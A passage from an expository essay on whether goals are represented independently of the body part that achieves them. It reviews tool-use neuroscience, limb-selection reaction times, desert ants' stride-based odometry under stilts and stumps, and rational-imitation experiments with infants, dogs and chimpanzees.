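To grip a piece of food, the monkey has to reduce the distance p between the tips of the pliers to the width of the food. It does this by closing its hand with ordinary pliers and by opening its hand with reversed pliers. Reversing the pliers is like wiring one motor of a robot arm backwards, except that the monkey can learn the reversed relation between its hand and the tips. With reversed pliers, a neuron linked to closing the fingers should be active while the tips open, whereas a neuron linked to grasping should still be active as the tips close on the food.

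Gallivan, McLean and colleagues (2013) summarise the outcome in *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use*. Many neurons that were active when the monkeys grasped with the hand were also active when they grasped with the tool, even with reversed pliers. This was true in both ventral premotor cortex (the lower part of the premotor area) and primary motor cortex. Their activity therefore tracked the closing of the tips, a task coordinate, rather than the movement of the fingers.

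Some neurons in the same premotor area, called mirror neurons, also respond when a monkey watches someone else act. *Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping* reports that almost all the cells that responded to the sight of a hand grasping also responded to the sight of pliers grasping, though they responded earlier and more strongly to the hand. Even cells that generalise across effectors may therefore do so only partly, favouring the familiar hand.

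Gallivan and colleagues tested the reversed tool in people. Thirteen right-handed volunteers grasped or touched a block with the right hand or with tongs whose ends opened as the hand closed. On each trial, the volunteers heard which action to make and then waited 12 seconds before moving, which let the researchers analyse the plan separately from the movement. The researchers first tested whether a classifier could distinguish a planned grasp from a planned touch for each effector. Then they trained it on the hand trials and tested it on the tool trials, and vice versa. Success in this second test means that the patterns for the two effectors share something.

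| What activity before the movement predicted | Brain areas |
|---|---|
| The hand's action only | Superior parieto-occipital cortex; an area active when people see bodies |
| The tool's action only | Supramarginal gyrus; an area active when people see tools |
| Both, but with no detectable shared pattern | Front of the intraparietal sulcus; motor cortex |
| Both, with a shared pattern | Middle and back of the intraparietal sulcus; dorsal and ventral premotor cortex |

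The block was in a different place for the hand and the tool, so a shared response to its position can't explain the last row. Similar finger movements can't explain it either. The results agree fairly well with the scans of people born without hands, in which premotor and parietal areas also distinguished actions across effectors.

Two areas fit this pattern less well. The superior parieto-occipital cortex distinguished reaching from grasping for both hands and feet in the earlier comparison, but here it did so only for the hand and not for the tool. It might be specific to parts of the body, or the scans might have missed a weak signal for the tool. In motor cortex, many of the monkeys' cells followed the tool's grasp, but the human scans found no shared pattern. Each point in a scan averages over many neurons, so the scans could miss a minority that followed the goal. Another possible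 reason for the difference is that the human analysis included the wait before the movement.

### What a shared pattern can prove

Even where the classifier succeeded, it was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that some information was present, but a shared pattern may not represent the goal.

Suppose the average difference in activity between a grasp and a touch is s + h for the hand and s + t for the tool, where s is common to both, h is specific to the hand and t is specific to the tool. A classifier trained on the hand can succeed on the tool because of s, whatever s represents. It might represent the goal, which is to close the fingers or the tool's tips on the block. It might also reflect the extra care that any grasp needs, or the word "grasp", which volunteers had to remember for 12 seconds in both conditions.

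Gallivan and colleagues checked whether the sound of the instruction could explain the shared patterns in premotor and parietal cortex. The instructions for hand and tool also produced a shared pattern in the part of the brain that first processes sound, but it appeared earlier than the premotor and parietal patterns and then faded, so the sound of the word is an unlikely explanation. The remembered meaning of the word is harder to exclude because it would last as long as the plan did.

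A pattern that researchers can read in brain activity may also play no part in controlling the movement. An engineer could estimate a car's speed from its tyre noise, although nothing in the car uses that noise to set its speed. Shared patterns can also arise when a person isn't planning to move. *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part* describes scans of 18 typical people and seven born without hands, who only watched others use tools with a hand or a foot. Their brain responses again depended on the type of action, whether a hand or a foot performed it. So some of the shared activity in other experiments could come from recognising an action instead of planning one.

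A classifier's failure to find a shared pattern is also weak evidence, since the pattern may be too fine or too faint for it to detect. The decisive test would be to disturb the shared activity and see whether the same error appears with every effector. Engineers who give several robot hands a common code can alter that code and see how all the hands respond, but brain scans alone don't allow such a test. The experiment with reversed pliers comes closer than the scans to identifying what the activity represents, because the goal and the finger movement were opposed. It doesn't show whether the monkeys' behaviour depended on those cells either.

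### Changing the rule between hand and cursor

A tool changes the relation between a movement and its result without changing the limb, and so does a computer cursor that moves at an angle to the hand. Either way, the agent needs a new mapping from movements to results to reach the same goal. Kang, Trach and McDougle (2026), in *Abstract Representations of Sensorimotor Transformations in Human Premotor Cortex*, asked whether the brain represents the mapping itself. Participants turned the wrist to move a cursor to targets under two rules, one that rotated the cursor's direction relative to the hand's and one that reflected it. The researchers compared the similarity of fMRI patterns across conditions, which let them separate the effects of the rule, the movement and the target.

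Activity patterns in premotor cortex depended on both the direction of movement and the rule in force, while those in primary motor cortex depended only on direction. This fits the idea that premotor cortex helps to select or apply the map and primary motor cortex processes the resulting command. People whose dorsal premotor cortex encoded the rule more strongly also performed better. This correlation makes it more plausible that the brain uses the information, but does not prove it.

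For some targets, the two rules required the same movement. If the rotation is φ and the mirror line lies at angle α, a target at angle t needs a hand movement at t − φ under the rotation and at 2α − t under the reflection. The two are equal when t = α + φ/2, and again at the opposite target. With a 90° rotation and a horizontal mirror line, for example, a target at 45° needs a movement at −45° under either rule.

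For such a target, a person can skip the calculation and recall the movement that worked before. Participants whose behaviour suggested that they relied more on recall had more overlap in dorsal premotor cortex between the activity patterns for the rule and those for the movement. Recall is quick, but the remembered movement stops working once the relation between hand and cursor changes again.

Fasola and colleagues also rotated a cursor, which people moved either with a joystick or by leaning the whole body. People who noticed small deviations with the joystick tended to notice them when leaning as well; the correlation between the two thresholds was 0.71. Without a distracting second task, people noticed a deviation half the time at about 27° with the joystick but 22° when leaning.

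Most of the difference arose in trials where people had to correct for the deviation by moving away from the midline, which made the target harder to reach. In those trials they were more sensitive when leaning. Fasola and colleagues suggest that the brain then relies more on signals from the effector in use, and that the sense of balance may provide an extra cue when the whole body moves. Leaning was also more accurate without vision, with an average error of 18 mm against 26 mm for the hand. The correlation might come from a shared system for monitoring movement, but it could partly reflect how well each person judges the path of a cursor, since both tasks used the same display.

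### Choosing the limb before the movement

Reaction times suggest that less of a movement plan carries over between limbs. People usually start a movement faster if they have just made a similar one, presumably because they can reuse part of the plan. If the reusable part did not depend on the limb, moving the left hand outwards should speed up a similar movement of the right hand.

Seegelke, Schonard and Heed (2021), in *Repetition effects in action planning reflect effector- but not hemisphere-specific coding*, had 20 people make pairs of movements with either hand or either foot. A symbol on a screen indicated each movement. When the second movement differed from the first in limb type, side and direction, people took 790 milliseconds to start it. They took only 716 milliseconds when they used the same limb again, even in a new direction. Neither using the other limb on the same side of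 the body (about 780 milliseconds) nor repeating only the direction gave a clear benefit. Another 20 people, told to move left or right instead of inwards or outwards, showed much the same pattern.

A standard model of decisions offers an explanation. It treats a choice as a signal that rises from a starting level z to a threshold a at an average rate v, so the time to respond is roughly

T = (a − z) / v + t₀,

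where t₀ covers everything outside the decision. Recent use of a limb could raise z, so that the signal has less far to go, or it could raise v. The version with a higher starting level fitted the data best. On this account, the limb that has just moved keeps a head start, whatever it has to do next.

Responses were by far the fastest when both the limb and the direction were repeated, but the symbol was repeated too, so people may have recognised it sooner. Seegelke and Heed (2025), in *Effector selection precedes movement specification*, removed this problem by using different symbols for the first and second movements. They tested only hand movements, and doubled the planned sample to 40 people because the first 20 gave inconclusive results. Repeating the direction made responses 45 milliseconds faster when the same hand moved again and 8 milliseconds faster when the other hand moved,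 a difference within the range they had defined as negligible.

Seegelke and Heed conclude that people first choose a hand and then work out the movement for it. A plan that didn't specify a limb, like the one in Raibert's model of handwriting, would predict some benefit carrying over from one hand to the other. They also cite an experiment by Herbort and Rosenbaum (2014), in which people could reach for either of two targets with either hand. Performance was more like that in trials where the experimenter chose the hand than in trials where the experimenter chose the target, which suggests that people chose the hand first even when they were free to choose the target.

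This is good evidence against one kind of shared plan but weaker evidence against shared goals. In the experiments with symbols, people moved a specified limb about 20 cm in a specified direction, with no object to touch or grasp. A goal such as "left hand outwards" describes a movement of the body, so little of it could carry over to another limb. When there is an object, a person could have the goal first, then choose a hand, and only then calculate the movement, and the reaction times would look the same.

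Some features of a movement do carry over from one hand to the other. Van der Wel and colleagues (2007) had people touch a row of targets in turn, lifting the hand over an obstacle between two of them. People kept lifting higher than necessary for several movements after the obstacle, even if they had switched hands after clearing it. Seegelke and Heed suggest that the obstacle may have led people to plan the shape of a path, which either hand could follow, whereas a simple movement in one direction needs no such plan. People in the obstacle experiment also knew in advance when they would switch hands, but Seegelke and Heed's participants learned which hand to use only when the symbol appeared. The time they spent choosing the hand may have hidden a small amount of time saved by repeating the direction.

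## Desert ants walking home on stilts

A goal to reach a place in the world can still depend on the body, if the agent stores the location in units that suit only one body. The best-known case is the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on the salt pans of North Africa. A forager may wander more than a hundred metres from its nest in search of dead insects. After finding one, it runs almost straight back to an entrance that is hard to see even from close by. It has few landmarks to guide it and no scent trail, because scent marks would not last in the heat and wind.

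The ant relies on *path integration*, keeping a running total of every stretch it walks so that it always has a direction and a distance back to the nest. *Path integration as the basic navigation mechanism of the desert ant Cataglyphis* (Ronacher, 2008) describes the standard demonstration. If a researcher picks up an ant at its food and puts it down somewhere else, the ant runs the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the food. Then it turns sharply and searches in widening loops around the spot where the nest would have been.

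If the ant walks a distance dᵢ in the compass direction φᵢ on each stretch of its route, the line back to the nest, called the *home vector*, is

H = −Σ dᵢ (cos φᵢ, sin φᵢ).

The ant's nervous system only approximates this sum, but it needs to be close, since a 5° error on a 100 m run takes the ant about 9 m to one side of the nest. The ant gets its directions mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. How it measures distance took much longer to explain. Ants carrying up to four times their own weight still ran the right distance, which counted against the idea that they measure it by energy use. The idea that ants use their strides dates from 1904, but nobody tested it directly for a century.

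### Changing the legs halfway through a trip

Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested it in 2006. In Tunisia, they connected a nest to a feeder by a straight channel 10 m long. The walls hid everything except a strip of sky, and the sand on the floor was too fine for the ants' eyes to resolve. After the ants had trained for at least a day, the researchers caught some at the feeder. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs to stumps halfway along the shin.

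The researchers then offered each ant a choice of food. Once it took a crumb, which showed it was ready to go home, they released it in a longer channel parallel to the first. A homing ant runs steadily until it has covered the distance to the nest, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth, searching for it. The researchers took the median of the first six turning points as the centre of the search.

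With 25 ants in each group, ants on normal legs searched at 10.20 m, ants on stilts at 15.30 m and ants on stumps at 5.75 m. The researchers put the altered ants back in the nest and tested them again after their next walk to the feeder. After making both trips on the same altered legs, the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 m and the ants on stumps at 10.25 m, about as accurately as normal ants.

Injury can't explain the first result, because it should have shortened every ant's run. An internal timer can't explain it either, because ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ants (0.29 against 0.31 metres per second), so a timer would have stopped them at about 9.5 m.

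### Predicting the error from the strides

Suppose the ant walks out a distance D with strides of length s. Its record is then N = D/s strides. If its strides have length s′ on the way home, it will start to search at

D′ = N s′ = D (s′/s).

High-speed video of other ants showed an average stride of 13.0 mm on normal legs, 14.8 mm on stilts and 8.6 mm on stumps. Ten metres is therefore about 769 normal strides, and the same number takes an ant 11.4 m on stilts and 6.6 m on stumps. The ant's compass readings don't depend on its legs, so in open country it should run in the right direction but go too far on stilts and stop short on stumps.

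The prediction is reasonable for the stumps but far too short for the stilts. In 2006 the team raised the figure for stilts to 14.25 metres, but only by assuming a speed of 0.48 metres per second, much faster than those ants' average. A 2007 follow-up dealt with speed more carefully.

Speed matters because ants take longer strides when they run faster. For normal ants, the follow-up found that stride length in millimetres was roughly 6.80 + 0.018v, where v is the speed in millimetres per second. A stride is 10.4 mm long at 200 mm per second and 14.0 mm at 400. An ant that ran out 10 m at the faster speed and counted its steps would record 714, and if it came home at the slower speed it would stop after 7.4 m. Real ants don't make this mistake when a heavy load slows them down. They must add up something closer to stride length, which is why the researchers prefer "stride integrator" to "step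 counter".

The stilts and glue made the ants' legs about 56% heavier and slowed their movement, so a plain average understates how much the stilts lengthened a stride. The follow-up therefore compared all the ants at 20 strides per second and adjusted for body size. It also added a group that had lost only their feet. The predictions below apply the change in stride length to the 10.20 m that normal ants ran.

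| Legs on the way home | Change in stride length | Predicted search (m) | Observed search (m) | Observed after both trips on these legs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | +31.5% | 13.4 | 15.30 | 10.55 |
| Feet removed | −15.1% | 8.7 | 6.95 | 9.55 |
| Cut at mid-shin | −27.7% | 7.4 | 5.75 | 10.25 |

The predictions based on stride length get the direction and order of the errors right, but they account for only about half to two-thirds of each error. Every group's error was 1.6 to 1.9 m larger than predicted. Clumsiness would not make one group overshoot and the others undershoot, so something else that changes with leg length probably contributed.

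Losing legs affected the ants' distance estimates much less than changing leg length did. In a later experiment, researchers removed or shortened two of the six legs at the feeder, and the ants stumbled on almost every other stride but still ran about the right distance. The researchers suggest that sense organs in the legs measure each stride. If those organs register the angle through which a leg swings, that would explain the result with stilts, because the same swing carries a longer leg farther without changing the signal. This explanation is still a guess. In *This paper changed my life*, a look back at the 2006 experiment, the neuroscientist Tuthill counts the neural basis of the odometer among the field's unsolved problems.

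### A place in the world, stored in strides

"Be at the nest" is an effector-invariant goal, since anyone could check it without knowing what legs the ant had used. But the ant's record of where the nest lies belongs partly to b, because the same 769 strides end in different places on different legs. As long as the legs stay the same, strides and metres increase together, and nothing in the ant's experience would reveal the difference between them. Similarly, a car's odometer counts turns of the wheel, so it reads too low after someone fits larger tyres.

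The record can even override good evidence about the world. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe a researcher carrying an ant from its food directly to the nest entrance. Although the smell of the nest is there and nestmates are running in and out, the ant hurries away in the direction that would have led home from the food. It fails to register that it has reached its target, which is the opposite of the error made by the two-jointed arm with the wrong link lengths, which registered success 11 cm from its target.

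Body units are sometimes appropriate. People judge whether they can climb a step partly by the length of their own legs, and the answer does depend on leg length. Body units cause problems when an agent uses them to store a fact unrelated to its body and its body then changes.

### Why the second trip came out right

Carey, in *When Ants Go Marching, They Count Their Steps*, a news report on the 2006 experiment, explained the second test by the ants "getting used to their new legs" and adjusting their pedometer. The ants may have done so, but the result doesn't require it. An ant that walks out on stilts records N′ = D/s′ strides, and the same number on the way home takes it

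N′ s′ = (D/s′) s′ = D.

The stride length cancels out as long as the ant makes both trips on the same legs and starts its running total from zero. The ant doesn't need to practice or know that its legs have changed. As Voegeli and colleagues report, the total returns to zero once the ant is inside the nest, where the researchers had put the altered ants after the first test.

Measuring a route again gives an ant an accurate new record but does not correct its old ones. Voegeli and colleagues also describe how ants keep the home vector in long-term memory, sometimes for days, and reverse it to find the same food again. An ant with new stilts should therefore leave the nest with an outdated memory of the feeder and, going by the first test, look for it at about 15 m. The second test could not reveal this error because the ants came upon the food at 10 m anyway. Removing the feeder on a later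 outward trip would help to test for it, since an ant still using its old record should run too far, while one that had learned its new stride length should search near 10 m.

Ants can correct stored vectors, at least when the route causes the error. In *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) trained ants on a one-way circuit. The ants walked northeast along one channel to a feeder, the researchers carried them south to a second channel, and the ants walked home northwest. The home vector from the outward walk pointed southwest, so it was wrong on every trip. After several days, ants released on open ground headed almost due west, about halfway between southwest and northwest. When they left the nest for food, they headed almost due east instead of northeast.

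In Collett and colleagues' model, the ant adds a correction C to its stored vector. L is the gap between the stored vector and the one the ant has walked when it reaches the nest. The remaining mismatch is C − L at the nest and C at the feeder, so no value of C removes both. If the ant adjusts C at each place to shrink the mismatch there, C settles between 0 and L, as the ants' headings suggest.

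This is calibration in the full sense, because it changes how the ant converts a stored record into movement. It took days of repeated trips and required places the ant could recognise by sight or smell without using its running total. It is unknown whether ants can correct for a change in leg length in the same way.

### A second record, from the eyes

Strides are the ants' main measure of distance but not their only one. As an ant walks, the ground appears to slide backwards beneath it, and this *optic flow* also carries information about distance. Ronacher and Wehner (1995), in *Desert ants Cataglyphis fortis use self-induced optic flow to measure distances travelled*, had ants walk on a transparent floor above a patterned belt. If the belt moves forwards at speed u while the ant walks at speed v, the ant sees the ground pass at only v − u. An ant trained over 10 m that relied on vision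 alone should then run

10 v / (v − u) metres.

At the belt's top speed this comes to about 26 m. The ants ran too far, but by much less. Wittlinger's team later calculated from these data that vision contributed just under 8%, since the ants overshot by 1.24 m, compared with the 16 m expected from vision alone. That figure may be too low because, as Ronacher and Wehner point out, the belt filled only part of the ants' downward view and kept moving when an ant stopped.

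A different method suggests a much larger share. Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018), in *Two distance memories in desert ants*, painted over the lower half of the ants' eyes for one or both stages of a 10 m trip.

| Lower eyes covered | Centre of search (m) |
|---|---|
| Neither way | 10.75 |
| Both ways | 11.30 |
| On the way out only | 9.80 |
| On the way home only | 5.70 |

Ants can evidently manage without optic flow if they have lacked it from the start, but they stop far too early if they have built up a visual record on the way out and then can't use it. When the researchers removed the paint from these ants as soon as they began to search, the ants set off again and went about 8 m farther, so the visual record was still intact.

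One explanation is that strides normally account for about 60% of the homeward run and vision for 40%, so an ant without vision stops after roughly 6 m. Wolf and colleagues also consider that the two memories might compete, with a full visual memory making the stride memory run down faster. Their data don't show which explanation is right, and the 40% is better read as the effect of one unusual conflict than as a fixed weight.

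The visual and stride records of distance also seem to have no common unit. In a related species, foragers sometimes carry nestmates, which see the ground go by but take no steps. Researchers separated such pairs after 10 m and found that the carried ants searched on the spot for a while, then walked back and searched at about 9.6 m. When the researchers covered the lower half of the carried ants' eyes before releasing them, the ants searched only around the release point. They could still walk and had a visual record of the distance, but could not convert that record into strides.

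Optic flow doesn't depend on stride length, but it is ambiguous about distance without a known length for scale. *Visual perception of travel distance for self-motion through crowds* gives eye height as one that people can use. Ground directly below an eye at height h passes at an angular speed of v/h, so over a distance D the total flow is D/h, which measures distance in units of eye height and so still depends on the body. Honeybees, which depend on optic flow much more than ants do, can badly misjudge distance when they fly at a different height. Ronacher recounts an experiment in which bees had learned to visit a feeder 70 m from the hive, and researchers then raised it 90 m into the air on a balloon. The direct distance grew to 114 m, but the bees' dances indicated about 25 m, because the ground seems to pass more slowly from higher up.

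Stilts raise an ant's eyes as well as lengthening its strides, so its visual and stride-based records of distance should both make it run too far. Stumps should have the opposite effect. The change in eye height could explain the part of the error that strides don't. Wittlinger's team thought this unlikely because vision had contributed little in the older data and the channel floor was covered with fine sand. But the later experiment with painted eyes also used fine grey sand, and vision made a difference of several metres.

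## Copying a demonstrator whose hands or mouth are occupied

An ant on stilts runs too far because it measured the route before its legs were lengthened. Anyone who learns by watching faces a similar problem from the start, because the demonstration comes from another body. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, call this the *correspondence problem*. The learner has to find actions for its own body that match what the demonstrator did, and there are several ways to match. For example, dolphins copying human trainers raised their tails when the trainers raised their legs.

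Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also describe simulations in which chess pieces copy one another, and their different rules of movement represent differences in build. Suppose a queen moves diagonally from a1 to d4 and then diagonally down to g1. A king can move in the same directions, but only one square at a time. If it copies the queen's movements, it moves one square up and to the right, then one square down and to the right, and ends on c1. If it copies the queen's path, it takes six moves, through b2, c3, d4, e3 and f2 to g1. If it copies only the end result, it can move along the bottom edge to g1 without going near d4.

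The choice comes down to how the learner measures error. Let the demonstrator's actions t₁ to tₖ lead to the states y₁ to yₖ, and let the learner's actions s₁ to sₖ lead to the states x₁ to xₖ. The learner tries to minimise

E = Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)),

where d measures how badly each step matches. If d ignores the states, only the movements count. If d ignores the actions, only the path counts, and if k is also 1, only the end result does. One action of the demonstrator may have to match several of the learner's, as when the king needs three moves to cover one of the queen's.

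Psychologists call copying the demonstrator's movements *imitation* and reaching the same result by one's own means *emulation*. Emulation suits an effector-invariant goal, but a learner who only emulates may discard a technique that matters for reasons the learner can't see.

### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult light up a box by touching it with her forehead. When the infants got the box a week later, 8 of 12 used their own foreheads, although a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and concluded that she might have chosen her head because it worked better.

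They tested this with 27 infants of the same age. In both conditions, the adult asked for a blanket and then lit a lamp with her forehead three times. For 13 infants, she laid the blanket loosely over her shoulders and left her hands in view. For the other 14, she pretended to be freezing and held the blanket closed with both hands. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen free hands copied the head movement (69%), compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21%). These figures come from the 2002 journal version. The 2001 paper reports 75% and 27%, but its chi-square statistic matches the 2002 figures exactly.

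Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants expect people to take the most efficient action available. The blanket explains why the adult used her head, so an infant with free hands has no reason to do the same. The infant keeps the goal of lighting the lamp but ignores the temporary limit on the adult's body. In earlier work that gives this reading some support, infants of 9 to 12 months watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. After the obstacle was removed, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them.

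However, every infant also pressed the lamp with a hand, and 9 of the 12 who copied the head movement had already lit the lamp by hand, so those 9 can't have needed their heads to light it. Gergely and colleagues suggest that the infants were looking for a hidden advantage to using the head, or reminding the adult of her funny trick. Either way, seeing that the adult's hands were free seems to have changed what the infants thought was worth trying, but not necessarily what they thought the goal was.

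### Balance and distraction as simpler explanations

Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation that doesn't require infants to reason about the adult. When infants bend to touch a lamp with their heads, they put their hands on the table to keep their balance. The adult whose hands were free also had them on the table, so the infants saw a movement that matched one they could make. Paulus and colleagues argued that such a match activates the infant's own plan for the movement, an effect called motor resonance. The adult who clutched the blanket had a different posture, so the match was poor.

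*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with three new postures in addition to the original two.

| The adult's hands | Free to press the lamp? | On the table? | Copying of the head movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting on the table | Yes | Yes | High |
| Holding a blanket closed | No | No | Low |
| Hanging under a buttoned blanket | Yes | No | Low |
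| Raised in the air | Yes | No | Low |
| Each holding a ball on the table | No | Yes | High |

Infants' copying depended on where the demonstrator's hands were, not on whether the hands were free. In a later experiment, Paulus's group mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without having to support themselves, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

The third explanation is that the blanket distracted the infants. It is strange to see an adult suddenly wrap herself up, and infants who stare at the blanket may take in less of what she does with her head. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) first repeated the original result: 10 of 14 infants copied the adult when her hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. For another group, the adult put the blanket on at the start of a five-minute warm-up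 and played ball without using her hands. These infants had much more time to notice that her hands were occupied, so Gergely's account predicts that few would copy her, but 11 of 15 did. The motor account also has trouble explaining this, because her hands were never on the table.

Beisert and colleagues also tried to distract infants by placing two red smiley faces on the table while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 infants copied, a rate between the two original results but not reliably different from either. Distraction can also explain Paulus's results, because raised hands and a buttoned blanket are unusual, whereas the infants had already seen the adult play with the balls.

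An observation from the first experiment counts somewhat against the distraction explanation. Of the 11 infants who saw occupied hands and did not copy, 6 pointed at the adult a week later, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues took this to mean that the infants remembered the head movement perfectly well, although an infant could have other reasons to point at someone familiar. The warm-up may also have done more than make the blanket familiar. Nothing stopped the adult from putting it down, so the longer she kept it on, the more she may have seemed to be choosing to keep her hands occupied.

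Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009) suggests that the kind of constraint matters. Twelve-month-olds copied less when the adult's hands were tied to the table, but not when they were merely covered. Nine-month-olds made no such distinction. The 12-month-olds' result is hard to explain with the motor account, because the tied hands were still on the table, which is the right place for them under that account. The result doesn't rule out distraction, since tied hands are an unusual sight.

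Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, objects to the original reading on theoretical grounds. To copy rationally, an infant would have to know what the adult's body could do, relate her body parts to its own, and think about what she would have done with free hands. Paulus argues that one-year-olds can do none of these things. Even children of two and a half, for example, had difficulty choosing the right helper when only one of two people was physically able to do a job. This raises a reasonable doubt about the original reading but does not refute it, because choosing a helper requires a child to compare two people and plan ahead, while an infant at the lamp might need only a rough expectation that people press things with their hands.

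### Repeating the lamp experiment

Several groups have replicated the original difference. Király and colleagues (2013) did too, but found it was much weaker when the adult neither spoke to nor looked at the infant. They now think infants treat an action performed for their benefit as a lesson and look for what is new in it.

Heimann and colleagues, by contrast, found that covering the adult's hands had no effect on whether children touched the lamp with their heads. They tested 30 children in a laboratory, at an average age of 16.6 months, and 33 at home or in day care, at an average of 13.3 months. The children clearly learned from the demonstration, since only 2 of 41 had done so without seeing one.

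| Head movement copied | Hands free or visible | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Király and colleagues | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

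With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on Heimann's difference is about 25 percentage points. An effect as large as the original 48 points is therefore unlikely under their conditions, but a moderate one is still possible. The adult in Heimann's study also gave no sign of being cold, so the infants had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket.

Researchers have repeated other infant experiments jointly across many laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, for instance, reports a preregistered study of whether infants prefer characters who help others. There seems to be no comparable study of the head touch, and the small experiments give conflicting evidence about its cause. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that Paulus's results have other explanations, and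 a later review cited by Heimann and colleagues finds some support for both the rational and the motor account. The difference between free and occupied hands is probably real under the original conditions. It is much less certain that infants produce it by reasoning about the adult's constraint, and Beisert's experiment with a familiar blanket is the best evidence that they do not.

### A rod, a paw and a ball

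Range, Virányi and Huber (2007) adapted the experiment for dogs. A box released food when a dog pulled down a wooden rod, and dogs that had seen no demonstration mostly used their mouths. A trained dog showed other dogs how to pull the rod with a paw. For some observers she carried a ball in her mouth, which gave her a reason to use the paw, and for others her mouth was empty. On their first success, observers mostly copied the paw only if her mouth had been empty, but this effect disappeared after the first trial.

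Only one of the two groups saw a ball in its demonstration, and seeing a ball might make dogs want to grab things with their mouths. Kaminski, Nitzschner and colleagues (2010), in *Do dogs distinguish rational from irrational acts?*, therefore added a demonstration in which the demonstrator's mouth was empty and the ball hung from the box. The table gives the number of dogs that used each method in their first success.

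| What the observer saw | Range and colleagues: mouth, paw | Kaminski and colleagues: mouth, paw |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 11, 2 | 9, 15 |
| Paw used, ball in mouth | 15, 4 | 11, 6 |
| Paw used, mouth empty, no ball | 3, 15 | 7, 9 |
| Paw used, mouth empty, ball hanging from the box | not tested | 8, 3 |

Across Kaminski's conditions, 19 of the 28 dogs that had seen a ball used the mouth, compared with 16 of the 40 that had not. Kaminski and colleagues conclude that the ball triggered a mouth response and that the dogs paid no attention to why the demonstrator had used her paw.

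The hanging ball shows that the original experiment had a flaw, but the evidence for the new explanation is weak. The fairest comparison is between the two groups that saw a demonstrator with an empty mouth. In those groups, 3 of 11 dogs used the paw when a ball was in view and 9 of 16 did when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Kaminski's dogs also had no initial preference for the mouth. The design depends on the paw being the worse method, since otherwise a demonstrator that uses its paw while its mouth is empty has done nothing that needs explaining. Kaminski and colleagues had trained every dog to use both mouth and paw on a toy ring and excluded 98 that did not pass, which may have removed the preference.

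In a second experiment, a person pointed to hidden food with a leg, either while holding a heavy book or with empty hands. Dogs followed the leg more often than chance in both conditions, with no reliable difference between them. This is weak evidence about whether dogs reason about why the person used a leg, because the leg shows where the food is in either case. But the dogs did accept a leg in place of a hand, whereas earlier work found that dogs ignore a person who points with a stick.

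In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026), who worked on the 2007 experiment, still counts its result as selective imitation but leaves open whether dogs think about the demonstrator's mind or only weigh the action, the goal and the visible constraints. Efficiency can't be the only thing that guides what dogs copy, because they also copy actions of their caregivers that contribute nothing to the physical goal (Mackie and Huber, 2024, *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*).

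The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed as well. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues (2007), in *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally*, tested chimpanzees raised by people. A man operated six devices by pressing them with his forehead or foot or by sitting on them, with his hands either free or occupied. Like the infants, the chimpanzees copied the unusual method more often when his hands had been free. But Paulus cites five experiments by Vonk and Subiaul (2009) in which chimpanzees did not direct their food requests to the person whose hands or feet were free to pass it. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, recognize successful actions, but fail to imitate them*, later found that chimpanzees could recognise which bodily actions had solved a problem but did not reproduce them on their own turn.

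### Adding a second demonstration

Whatever went on in the infants' minds, an ideal learner would also treat the two demonstrations differently. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses. Under L, the adult wants the lamp lit and any body part will do. Under F, the forehead itself matters. After the adult uses her head, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(F | head) / P(L | head) = [P(head | F) / P(head | L)] × [P(F) / P(L)].

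If her hands are occupied, both hypotheses predict that she will use her head. The fraction in square brackets for the head movement is then about 1, so the learner finds out nothing about whether the forehead matters. If her hands are free, the head movement is unlikely under L. If it has, say, a 1 in 20 chance under L and is nearly certain under F, seeing it raises the odds in favour of F about twentyfold.

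Each infant saw only one version of the demonstration, so any inference behind the figure of 1 in 20 had to draw on what the infant already knew about how people press things. A learner without that knowledge, such as a robot trained on a video of a single person, could not tell whether using the forehead was part of the goal or just a way to work around the blanket.

A second demonstration can supply the missing information. If the same adult uses her head while she holds the blanket and her hand once she has put it down, F is wrong, because it predicts the head both times. The body part changes with the constraint, but the lamp lights up both times, so lighting the lamp is a good candidate for the goal. The table and the adult's chair also stay the same, though, and ruling them out would take demonstrations that vary them. Algorithms that infer constraints from behaviour depend on the same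 kind of variation.

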